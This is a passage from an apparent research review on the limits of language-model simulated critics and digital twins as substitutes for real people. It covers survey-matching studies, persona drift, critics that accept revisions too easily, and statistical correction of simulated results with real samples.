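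Evidence is mixed on whether simulated answers vary as much as real ones. All nine models in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) left out answers that people gave in the European Social Survey. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), which used Mandarin-language data, language models kept 84% to 85% of the real variance, while a random forest, a standard statistical method, kept 72%. So language models don't always reduce variance more than other methods do. The best language model still got only 52.1% of individual answers right, which the paper describes as too low to replace a survey.

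Tests of what simulated cultural critics write are rarer than tests of which option they choose. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write self-descriptions and short biographies for different groups. The texts for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were more alike and used more of the words that distinguish a group from others. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in a language other than English, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. On opinion questions, two of the five models gave answers that were further from real people's than random answers were.

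Researchers have matched simulated cultural groups to real ones on average answers to familiar questions and on part of the variation in those answers. They have barely tested whether the simulated critics give the same reasons as real people, and the critics' stereotyped self-descriptions give a reviewer little cause to trust those reasons.

### Political perspectives

In early work from 2022, a group of political scientists gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, first-person backstories and called the resulting population a silicon sample. They compared human data with GPT-3's free-form text about partisans, its predicted votes and the correlations between its answers, and judged it a promising tool for studying American opinion.

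In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee et al. prompted ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo with personas that had demographic and political traits, and asked how each persona felt about various social and political groups. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* lists this among several studies that found too little variance. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work in which synthetic samples matched people's averages but not their spread, and gave different results when used to estimate how one trait relates to another.

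The Pew surveys repeat the test with a 2026 model. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) compares approval of Trump's performance as president:

| | People, January | Twins, January | People, April | Twins, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 46% | 34% | 46% |
| Democrats and leaners | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Republicans and leaners | 72% | 88% | 69% | 88% |

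By April, 31% of real Republicans did not approve, compared with 12% of their twins. Pew found errors like this especially common when opinion had shifted after the model's training data ended. But old data can't explain the whole gap, because the twins' 88% approval is higher than real Republican approval in any of Pew's polls since the start of 2025, when it peaked at 84%. Pew also found that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). A panel of simulated partisans may therefore look more divided than the real parties are, and drafters could give up on a wording that both parties would accept.

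A persona prompt can fail even when it explicitly states a view unusual for the persona's demographic group. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes replace the position they were given with one typical of that group. If a reviewer asks for a religious conservative who wants patients to decide for themselves, they should check that the simulated critic expresses that view.

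The stereotype may also depend on the model. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), models playing partisan personas read briefing material and then answered questions about a political party. For questions about the opposing party, GPT-5.1's answers changed in the wrong direction, while Gemini's changed by about as much as people's did. For questions about the persona's own party, GPT-5.1's answers changed in the right direction but too far, and Gemini's changed in the wrong direction. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each came within five points of the real results on some questions, but these were only partly the same questions. If only one model attributes an objection to a political camp, it is safer to treat the objection as that model's stereotype of the camp.

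Good results on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report a simulation that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the paper, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Even so, the finding is a reason not to judge simulated critics of a draft by their accuracy on familiar polling questions.

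In the political tests, simulated groups have matched the average answers of some real groups, most clearly Democrats, but have mostly failed to match the spread of answers. The older GPT-3 work looked at free text, but the newer tests mostly score answers chosen from fixed options, so they don't show whether a simulated conservative objects for reasons that conservatives would recognise.

### Moral perspectives

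There is less evidence about moral traditions, and most of it comes from tests built for other purposes. In *SimBench*, models predicted stated attitudes better than choices in moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a train so that it kills two people instead of five. They did very badly on questionnaires about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs, often worse than if they had predicted an even split among the answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for a model to adopt views it has learned to avoid. If they are right, the simulated critics whose morality differs most from the developer's will also be the least accurate.

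Models' scores fell when Hu and colleagues asked them to predict the answers of a specific group instead of the whole population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are, at 9.91 points, compared with 4.97 for political groups and 1.24 for men and women. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so these losses are probably close to the worst case. But religious differences are likely to matter a great deal for a sentence about dying.

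People within a moral tradition argue with one another, and a Kantian may disagree with other Kantians about assisted dying. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* describes a 2026 study in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated more strongly than real philosophers' answers do. A further round of training only partly solved the problem.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) is the most relevant to the end-of-life sentence because it studies moral reasoning about healthcare. Models resembled people at some stages of that reasoning but differed from them systematically on the consequential decisions. A simulated critic might therefore list the considerations a family would weigh but reach a different decision than the family would. Drafters could use the list and ignore the critic's decision.

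On moral questions, models have matched some of people's stated attitudes and some steps of their reasoning. They have matched people's choices and the variety within a tradition less well, so a reviewer who needs the view of a particular tradition should show the output to several people in that tradition.

### Why a good survey score doesn't find objections

A simulation could get every percentage right and still be useless for criticising a draft. Suppose 40% of real respondents and 40% of simulated ones reject the end-of-life sentence. The simulation would score 100, even if the real respondents object that a wish to die can reflect missing care while the simulated ones all say that the sentence disrespects elders. The score would miss this difference because the daughter and the disabled activist would both tick "disagree".

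A simulation can also fail in the opposite way, by listing every objection to the sentence but wrongly predicting that 90% would reject it.

Survey questions also list the possible answers in advance. The point of asking for criticism is to get answers nobody listed, and a model choosing among five options never has to produce one. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) makes this case for simulations in general, arguing that open questions are especially useful when nobody knows the full range of answers.

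Open-ended answers from simulated groups can look more varied than they are. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), real and synthetic participants explained their choices in usability tests. The synthetic answers repeated words less often than the real ones but varied less in meaning, with a semantic diversity score of 0.70 against 0.76. Reviewers who judge the variety of a batch of critiques by its wording will overrate it, so they need to count the distinct points.

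### Recall and precision

Recall and precision, two measures from the study of search systems (information retrieval), can be used to compare simulated critics' objections with real people's. Recall is the share of real people's objections that the simulated critics also raised. Precision is the share of the simulated objections that real people also raised. To calculate them, a reviewer collects objections to the same draft from both groups, merges those that make the same point, and matches one list against the other.

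In an invented case, simulated critics raise 18 distinct objections to the end-of-life sentence and real people raise 25, with 12 on both lists.

> recall = 12 / 25 = 48%
>
> precision = 12 / 18 = 67%

Some of the objections might look like this:

| Invented objection | Real people | Simulated critics |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients want their relatives to decide | Raised | Raised |
| A wish to die may come from a lack of care at home | Raised | Raised |
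| The assistant can't tell whether the patient or a relative is typing | Raised | Missed |
| A patient may want something different after a bad night | Raised | Missed |
| "Decisive" may conflict with the law on end-of-life care | Not raised | Raised |

The simulated critics missed 13 objections that nobody would have known about without asking real people. They also raised six that no real person did. Low precision isn't necessarily bad, because an unmatched objection, such as the point about the law, may be correct and worth acting on. Precision indicates how much unmatched output someone will have to read and judge.

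A recall of 48% is hard to interpret alone, because real people miss things too. The reviewer can show the draft to a second group of real people of the same size. If that group raises 15 of the first group's 25 objections, its recall is 60%, and the simulated critics' recall is four-fifths of that. The comparison is only fair if both lists are about the same length, because longer lists almost always raise recall and usually lower precision.

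Overall recall can also hide poor results for the people the review was meant to help. Suppose five of the 25 real objections came from ventilator users, and the critics found one of those five and 11 of the other 20. Their recall is then 20% for ventilator users and 55% for everyone else. Recall is worth calculating separately for each affected group, and again for the objections people called serious.

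Recall and precision depend on what counts as a match. One reader may decide that "family comes first" covers a woman's complaint that her brother spoke over her father, and another may not. If a lenient reader accepted three more matches like that, recall would rise to 60% and precision to 83%. Two people should match the lists independently, without knowing which came from the model, and count two objections as a match only if the same edit to the draft would answer both.

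A match also doesn't show who holds the view. If the critic playing the daughter raises the activist's point, the point counts towards recall and the drafters can use it, but they can't claim that families like hers object for that reason.

### Published comparisons, and getting more variety

Spangher and colleagues ran something close to this test when they compared model-written comments on American regulations with public ones, as described earlier. In these terms, GPT-5's recall reached 60%, but its precision was only about 20%.

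*Synthetic Founders* (2025) compares themes from real startup founders with those from simulated ones. Some themes appeared in both and others partly overlapped. Only the real founders were sceptical of radical "moonshot" ideas, and only the simulated ones warned about overlooking people's traumatic experiences. Neither study involved AI values, so a developer would have to run the count on its own drafts.

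Some prompts may improve the figures. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, revise short summaries. The model rewrote them too readily when it wasn't first asked whether a summary needed changing. Forcing critics to object probably lowers precision in a similar way.

Reviewers often add more demographic labels to raise recall. Wang and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by asking models open questions, such as what harm might come from an app for renting other people's personalities. They compared demographic labels such as race and gender with personality types, star signs, and random personas written by crowdworkers, which contained details like the name of someone's cat. Every model could produce its widest range of answers without demographic labels. The random personas usually produced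 the most variety, although some of it came from answers that repeated the persona's details.

A wider range of answers may not raise recall, since the extra answers may match nobody's real concerns. But random personas take little effort to try, and they avoid treating a person's race or disability as the source of all their opinions. It seems better to take the personas from people than to have a model write them. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (Lazik, Katins and colleagues, 2025), 54 participants saw ten personas written by human experts and ten written by GPT-4o. They found GPT-4o's personas more informative and consistent, but also more stereotyped.

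## Whether simulated critics give way too easily when the draft is revised

In the first round of a review, the drafters collect objections. They then revise the text and ask the same critics whether the change is enough. A simulated critic that did well in the first round may do badly in the second, because it now has to reproduce how much a revision would change the opinion of the person it represents.

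Take the woman whose father would never contradict his eldest son in front of the doctors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she rates the end-of-life sentence 3 out of 10 and would accept anything she rates 7 or higher. Her rating would rise to 8 if a revision told the assistant to ask whether the patient has spoken to anyone alone, but would stay at 3 if the revision only replaced "decisive" with "the main consideration". A model simulating her could write her objection perfectly and still give both revisions an 8.

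Drafters can judge a simulated critic's objection on its merits, but the critic's approval of a revision is useful only if the real person would approve too. If that person wouldn't, the drafters will stop working on a problem they had already found.

A simulated critic gives way too easily if it accepts a revision that doesn't answer its objection. A critic that never changed its view would also be unrealistic, since real people changed theirs in the Habermas Machine experiments.

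### Predicting how far people move

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared changes of mind one person at a time. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three comments from a Reddit forum devoted to changing people's views, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

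Six models then simulated each participant: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, along with the same three comments.

Only Llama's predictions of the second rating were clearly too high or too low overall. The other models also made large errors, but these mostly cancelled out because they went in opposite directions. GPT-5 Mini's errors averaged out to almost zero (0.01 points), yet its predictions missed the individual's rating by 0.82 points on average. The average miss ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini to 0.90 for Llama, which is large on a five-point scale.

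All six models changed their ratings more often than people did, but tended to move in smaller steps. In a review with several rounds, a critic that concedes one point each time goes from "strongly disagree" to "agree" in three rounds. Pohl and colleagues warn of a related problem they call simulation drift, in which errors carry forward because each round starts from the stance the previous round produced. They tested only a single round, so the drift is a prediction.

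The models also failed to predict which comments had persuaded which people. Their rankings scored between −0.04 and 0.02 on average, where 1 means the same ranking as the person's and −1 means the reverse. A model tended to favour the same comments whatever persona it was playing, while real people disagreed with one another. A drafter who asks a simulated critic which of two changes would satisfy that critic may therefore learn mostly which one the model itself tends to favour.

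### The starting stance matters more than the profile

These results depended on giving the models people's real first ratings. When the models had to predict those ratings from the rest of the profile, all six produced too few strong opinions. Every model's predictions of the second rating, which were based on those predicted first ratings, were then clearly skewed.

Removing demographic details, personality scores or both had no consistent effect on the three models Pohl and colleagues tested this way. Qwen3's tilt became statistically significant when the researchers removed only the demographic details, but not when they removed both. GPT-5 Mini did about as well without either as it did with both, and Llama's predictions were tilted in every condition. Among the real participants, hardly any demographic or personality trait predicted who would change their mind.

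A reviewer who knows someone's actual view of a draft may therefore be able to leave out that person's age, ethnicity and education, which would also give the model less to base stereotypes on. But the researchers deliberately avoided topics so closely tied to people's identities that they would refuse to change their minds. Religion or disability could matter more when a sentence in the draft is about dying.

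The wording of the question also affected some models. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the statement they rated was in favour of it, but by only 0.05 when the statement was against it. Real people moved by 0.43 and 0.36 points, a difference small enough to be chance. A critic might likewise judge a revision differently when asked whether the new sentence "answers" the objection than when asked whether it "fails to answer" it. Asking both ways would show whether this happens.

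### Closed-minded characters that still agree

Giving a critic a stubborn character may not make it argue stubbornly. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents simulating people act in conversation as their survey answers predict, which they call behavioural coherence. Each agent rated a statement from 1 to 5 and answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it. The researchers then had pairs of agents discuss the statement, and another model scored how much each pair agreed, also from 1 to 5.

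As one would expect of people, agents generally agreed less the further apart their ratings were. With Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from 2025, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs who had given the same rating to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. But among the opposed pairs, the least open-minded agreed the most, whereas psychological theory predicts that they should agree the least. Instructions to take a firm stance also had the opposite of the expected effect, raising agreement between opposed agents by 0.20 points. Only one of the nine models tested behaved as expected on openness, and a different one was the only model to do so on firm stances.

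Several things weaken this evidence. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers compared them with theories about people rather than with real conversations. The openness score counted every "yes" as openness, even to a question about standing firm on well-researched decisions. The judge also seems unreliable. In one published example, two agents both say they prefer autumn to spring, and the judge scores their agreement at 2 out of 5. It may have been scoring whether they agreed with the statement that spring is better, not with each other.

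The study therefore can't show how often a stronger model would give in, but it does give reviewers a reason to test whether the instruction "do not give in easily" has any effect before relying on it.

### Losing the character over a long conversation

A critic may also give way because the model gradually stops playing the character, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,200 conversations using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, split equally between student and friend. After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the latest messages showed each of 18 ADHD symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

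| What the student model received during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| The full persona again | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| A new instruction naming the behaviours that had faded or become too strong | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

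The ranges cover two versions of the same treatment, one given on a fixed schedule and one triggered when the score had moved too far. Neither timing was consistently better. The 87% probably overstates how well the last method worked, because the model that wrote the corrections could see the same judges' ratings that the researchers used to score the result. The study also included no real students, whose symptoms might become less visible as a conversation goes on.

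Repeating the full persona is easy to adopt for simulated critics. Each repetition would include the critic's interview or profile, starting stance and original objection. It may be simpler still to start a new conversation for every revision and supply this material at the beginning, so that the critic can't drift over a long conversation. Leins and colleagues didn't test this alternative.

The most effective method is riskier for a critic than for the simulated student, because the student's symptoms should stay the same throughout a chat, while a critic must be free to change its verdict. If a monitor keeps steering the critic back to its first position, the critic will reject good revisions as well as bad ones. A reviewer should remind the critic who it is without steering its verdict.

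### The simulated Republicans

The closest published test of a critic's response to revised wording comes from journalism. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, rewrite ten opinion headlines to make conservatives more receptive to them. The headlines came from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news outlet. In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones. For example, Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became his "criticism" of it.

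The researchers analysed the ratings of 176 Republicans, who saw each headline in either its original or its softened version. They then had o3-mini simulate each person, using that person's age, gender and race, familiarity with each topic, and scores for trust in the media, mental flexibility and attachment to being conservative. They gave it the same versions of the headlines that the person had seen.

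A second experiment allowed deeper changes. One headline went from calling Trump's order "a license to discriminate" to describing his stance as "viewed as permitting discrimination". The table shows how much the rewriting changed conservative readers' ratings in each experiment. Readers rated bias from 0 to 6 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Word swaps: people | Word swaps: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
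|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The word swaps had no detectable effect on people, but the simulated readers responded on every measure. Reframing did work on people, and the simulation got the direction right while exaggerating most of the effects. (The gap on trustworthiness was small enough to be chance.)

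The simulation also wrongly predicted whom reframing would persuade. Simulated readers responded more if they had a strong partisan identity, but real readers did not. Among real readers, reframing worked best on those who distrusted the media. The second experiment also included liberals, and three of the six models that Feroz and Kunst eventually tested wrongly predicted a backlash among them.

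In an additional check, 100 other Republicans saw the original and softened headlines side by side and rated the softened ones slightly less biased (59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1 for the originals). People can notice that a text has improved without finding it any more acceptable when they read it alone. A critic should therefore rate the new sentence on its own, because asking whether it is better encourages the critic to say yes.

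### When one model drafts, revises and criticises

In the first experiment, o3-mini softened the wording and then played the readers who responded to it. A developer who uses one model to draft, revise and criticise would create the same closed loop. The critic playing the dead man's daughter might accept a change from "decisive" to "the main consideration", and the review would then record her objection, the revision and her acceptance, even though nobody had yet arranged for a patient to speak in private.

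Using a different model as the critic is sensible, but it may not help much. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five more OpenAI models, and all of them responded to o3-mini's word swaps, so a model's preference for its own writing can't be the whole explanation. Newer models were no better, and GPT-5 exaggerated the effects of reframing more than any other model on three of the four measures. Feroz and Kunst tested only OpenAI models, but Pohl and colleagues found that models from five companies all changed their ratings too often.

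Repeated revision makes the problem worse if the drafters stop as soon as the critic accepts. Let p be the chance that the critic wrongly accepts an inadequate revision. If each verdict is independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in n attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20%, that chance is 67% after five attempts. Real verdicts won't be fully independent, but extra attempts can't lower the chance. A drafting model that reads the critic's replies can also learn which phrases win approval. It would help to keep a few critics out of the revision process and show them only the final text.

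### Measuring the rate of surrender

A team can measure how easily a simulated critic gives way before relying on its verdicts. It first asks real people in the affected group to rate the original sentence and give their main reason. In every round, the critic then receives the rating and reason of the person it represents. If nobody has supplied this starting stance, the critic's first objection may still be useful, but the results of Pohl and colleagues don't support trusting its verdict on a revision.

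The team should then include some revisions that ought to fail. These invented examples are for the critic whose father couldn't speak freely in front of his son:

| Revision shown to the critic | What it changes | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence, presented as a new version | Nothing | Reject |
| "In end-of-life matters the assistant gives the patient's own wishes the final say, whatever relatives prefer." | Only the wording | Reject |
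| "The assistant treats the patient's wishes as decisive after asking whether more help at home would change them." | Answers the disabled activist instead | Reject |
| "The assistant treats the patient's wishes as decisive after asking whether the patient has been able to express them in private." | Answers the objection | Accept |

The critic shouldn't know which revisions were planted. It can first copy the words that answer its objection, or write "none", and then rate the sentence on the same scale as before. The rating keeps a small concession from counting as full acceptance, and the copied words let a person check the verdict quickly.

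The rate of surrender is the share of inadequate revisions that the critics accept. Suppose 40 critics each judge the first three revisions, all of them inadequate, and accept in 54 of the 120 judgments, a rate of 45%. The 40 people they represent should judge the same revisions, because people sometimes accept inadequate revisions too. If the people accept in 12 of their 120 judgments, their rate is 10%, and the critics give way four and a half times as often.

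A critic that rejects everything has a surrender rate of zero, so the team also needs to record how often critics turn down the fourth revision when the real person accepts it. The team can also compare the critics' predictions with a rule that predicts nobody's rating will change, which may be hard to beat because many people keep their first rating. If the critics' predictions are further from people's new ratings than the rule's are, the simulation has added nothing to the starting stance.

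The rates should be broken down by group and by round, since a critic may reject the first empty revision but accept the third. If critics accept far more of the planted revisions than people do, the drafters can still use the critics' first objections but should disregard any later approval.

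## Using simulated critics together with real ones

A simulated critic can write a useful first objection, but drafters have little reason to trust it when it approves a revision or estimates how many people object. Real people can supply both judgments, and drafters can include them in two ways without asking thousands. Drafters can have simulated critics find faults in the draft first, so that real people don't spend time on badly worded sentences. Or they can put the same question to a large simulated sample and a small real one, then use the real answers to correct the simulated result.

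Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call the first approach "simulate-then-validate" and the second statistical calibration. They contrast both with the riskier practice of checking a simulation on one task and then trusting it on another. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. On socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77% to 42%. Value documents cover many sensitive subjects, so simulated critics that do well on one draft statement may do badly on the next.

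### Sending simulated critics in first

*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for faults in a questionnaire before researchers pay anyone to answer it. The tool creates 50 personas from the target population, each with a short biography written without access to the questionnaire. An open model, GLM-5.2, answers every question as each persona, and the tool keeps the reasoning the model writes before each answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then checks this reasoning for problems, such as personas interpreting a question differently.

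One question was how often people had come across online content made or altered with AI in the past 30 days. One persona answered "not sure" because it knew little about how AI produces content. Another answered "often" because it knew a lot and would notice. Their reasons showed that both were judging their ability to spot AI content, which the answers alone would not have revealed. The question therefore mixed up how much people had seen with how much they could recognise.

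Hazra and colleagues don't treat any single persona as an authority on the people it represents. They look only at disagreement across the whole set, because they consider a question with several incompatible readings defective no matter who produced them. The argument works well for wording, because a drafter can reread the sentence and see whether the second reading is possible. One researcher who tried the tool thought its Indian personas seemed to be from the 1980s but still found the critiques accurate. The argument doesn't apply to values. If 50 personas split over whether families should decide together, the split may exist only in the model and not among the people the personas represent.

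The concrete cases suggested earlier for testing a mediator's wording can separate the two, if each simulated reader says what the sentence requires and then whether that would be right. Here is an invented case for the end-of-life sentence:

> A woman with dementia wrote five years ago that she never wanted a feeding tube. Today she nods when a nurse offers her one. Her daughter asks the assistant whether to agree to it.

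| Invented reading of "the patient's own wishes" | Advice the sentence then requires |
|---|---|
| What she wrote while she could still weigh the decision | Refuse the tube |
| What she indicates today | Accept the tube |
| What her daughter believes she would want | Ask the daughter, then follow her answer |

If the simulated readers disagree about what the sentence requires, the drafters can fix the wording before any real person sees it. If the readers agree on what it requires but disagree about whether that is right, the drafters have found a possible dispute and should put this case to real families.

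### What the first pass found

Hazra and colleagues tested the tool on one of their own surveys, which had 112 questions after they split up the grid questions. They compared the tool with a pilot of six paid participants and with Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing the survey without any simulated people. Only two of the six participants gave critical comments. Four of the researchers rated the critiques from 0 to 3, and the averages were 2.44 for the tool, 2.31 for the model alone and 1.53 for the human participants.

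The tool's main advantage over the model alone was that it found more faults. It reported 82 in the questions, compared with 34 for the model alone. It found 49 important faults that the model alone missed, and missed 11 that the model alone found. But the tool's critic ran on a newer model than the comparison did and worked from a list of known survey faults, so the simulated readers may account for only part of the difference. A review team could easily test this by having one model criticise the same draft with and without the simulated readings.

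Twelve researchers then tried the tool on their own studies. One was preparing a survey of women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia, with a question about whether a wife could use her husband's phone. The tool flagged that the question made no sense for women without husbands, and many of the women she studies are widowed, unmarried or heads of their own households. Drafters could make the same mistake by referring to "the family" when some patients have none.

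The researchers lowered the tool's severity ratings 199 times and raised them 51 times. Four said using the tool took less time than reviewing the study on their own, and five said it took more.

Using the simulated pass to choose what real people discuss is also risky. If drafters consult families only about sentences that divided the simulated critics, families will never see an issue on which those critics wrongly agreed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as survey respondents, accepts them for a pilot that asks only which way an effect is likely to go, but finds no support for replacing a human sample. It is safer to use the simulated pass to repair wording and add questions, but never to remove questions.

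### Correcting a simulated percentage

The second approach starts from a fixed question, such as "Do you object to this sentence?" Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 people and 30% of them object. It also asks 200 real people, and 46% object. When it simulates those same 200 people, only 28% of the simulations object. Among the people it can check, the simulation is therefore 18 percentage points too low. (All of these figures are invented.)

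Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, adds that gap to the large simulated average:

> corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (real answer − simulated answer) for the same people
>
> = 30% + (46% − 28%) = 48%

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) writes the same estimator in symbols. With N simulated people who have no real answer, n people who have both, y for a real answer and f for a simulated one, it is

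> θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The simulated sample alone would have given 30%, which is wrong despite its margin of error of about one point. The 200 people alone give 46%, plus or minus seven points. The correction moves this to 48% because the simulation produced a slightly higher share of objectors among the 10,000 than among the 200, which suggests that the 200 happened to include slightly too few.

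That suggestion deserves attention only if the simulation can tell who objects and who doesn't. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ, that controls how much the simulation counts:

> estimate = 46% + λ × (30% − 28%)

A weight of 1 gives the 48% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. If ρ is 0.3 in this example, the best weight is about a third and the estimate is 46.6%. A weight of 1 would then be worse than ignoring the simulation, because the estimate would be as uncertain as one from only about 150 real people. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that choosing the weight from the data is essentially never worse than ignoring the simulation or counting it fully.

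### How many people the simulation is worth

With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, the real sample counts as

> effective sample = n / (1 − ρ²)

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give a version for a limited simulated sample, in which the variance of the estimate falls by at most ρ² / (1 + n/N). The formula above is what remains when N is enormous. For 200 real people, the two versions give nearly the same figures:

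| Correlation ρ | Effective sample, unlimited simulations | Effective sample, 10,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 385 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of real people needed falls by a fraction of about ρ². When ρ is 0.3, a developer could ask 182 people instead of 200, and when ρ is 0.7, it could ask 102.

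A correlation of 0.7 is very high for human opinions, and it is impossible in this example. The simulation predicts far fewer objectors than there are, so even if everyone it picked out did object, the correlation would be only 0.68. At a correlation of 0.3, the simulation adds as much information as 20 more people would, which narrows the margin of error from 6.9 points to 6.6.

The calculation assumes that the 200 people and the 10,000 come from the same population, or that the developer knows enough about both to reweight them. It also assumes that the model has not learned from the 200 answers, either in training or through adjusted persona prompts.

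The simulations of both groups also need the same kind of grounding data, since an error measured on critics built from interviews doesn't apply to critics built from labels. A developer that wants 10,000 interview-based critics would need 10,000 interviews, so the large simulated sample would no longer be cheap. Finally, the guarantees apply to large samples. As Hullman and colleagues stress, no method can promise an unbiased answer from one finite sample.

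### What the savings have been in practice

Correcting simulated answers with real ones has worked much better at removing bias than at reducing the number of people a team needs to survey. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this with two panel surveys on nutrition, politics and economics. Simulated answers alone were off by 24% to 86%. Correction brought this below 5%, but increased the effective sample by 14% at most. The researchers also found that a team with a fixed number of real answers should use most of them for correction, rather than using them all to fine-tune the model, as many teams do.

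An earlier experiment described by Hullman and colleagues concerned moral dilemmas, so it is closer to a value review. Researchers combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

Wang and colleagues found digital twins even less predictive. They used twins that GPT-4.1-mini had produced from the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. For 12 behavioural experiments, they measured how well the twins predicted who would respond more or less strongly than others shown the same version of a task. The median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, which would reduce the variance by 6.7% even with unlimited simulations.

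They then tested whether twins could make up the shortfall in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. This would require a correlation of about 0.32. The twins never made up the shortfall in 500 simulations of each of the 12 experiments at their actual sizes.

Twins can match people's average response and still contribute nothing here. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the standardised effect was 0.76 for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between people and their twins was 0.003. The twins reproduced the average effect but didn't show which people it affected most. In another experiment, the twins got the direction of the effect wrong but had the highest correlation of all the experiments. A developer that validates its critics only by comparing averages could therefore choose the wrong ones for this purpose.

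These experiments had little to do with the twins' personal details, so the researchers added a study of how American partisans think the other party sees them. They ran six models, including GPT-5.4, which had the highest average correlation, 0.222. Newer models usually predicted the overall results better, but the largest saving was only 6.9%, and richer descriptions of each person did not reliably help. The earlier results of Ahn and colleagues are consistent with this. If their squared correlations of 1.8% to 10.8% held for a single question about a draft, 200 people would count as between 204 and 224.

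Hullman and colleagues ask whether a team that has collected enough real answers to measure the simulation's bias might be just as satisfied with those answers alone. For most draft statements, it probably would, because recruiting 20 more people is simpler than building and checking thousands of simulated critics. Using simulation to reduce the number of real answers needed is more attractive when each one is expensive to collect, as with ventilator users, but a small group also makes the correlation harder to measure. With 30 people, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily be measured as anything from 0 to 0.6.

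A single correction can also hide large errors for some groups. Suppose the simulation underestimates objections by 17 points for most people and by 60 for ventilator users. Adding 18 points to every group's figure could give the right total and still badly misreport objections among the people the sentence affects most. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that when the quality of predictions varies like this, adding more of them can make an estimate worse. A developer that wants a figure for ventilator users has to ask ventilator users and correct their simulated answers separately.

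The same unevenness appears between questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a model that is good at predicting who would pay extra for an oat-milk latte but bad at predicting who would ban gas stoves. The best plan would ask more real people the second question. A developer with 50 draft statements would want to do the same, but can't know which responses the model predicts badly until some real people have answered.

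### Objections that nobody has listed

The correction counts answers to a question somebody has already written. To estimate how many people object to the end-of-life sentence because the assistant can't tell who is typing, the developer first needs to have that objection on its list. It can then mark each real and simulated person as holding it or not, and apply the formula. What the method can do for an objection depends on who raised it:

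| Who raised the objection | What the developer can estimate |
|---|---|
| Real people and simulated critics | How common it is, with a saving that depends on ρ |
| Only real people | How common it is, from the real sample alone |
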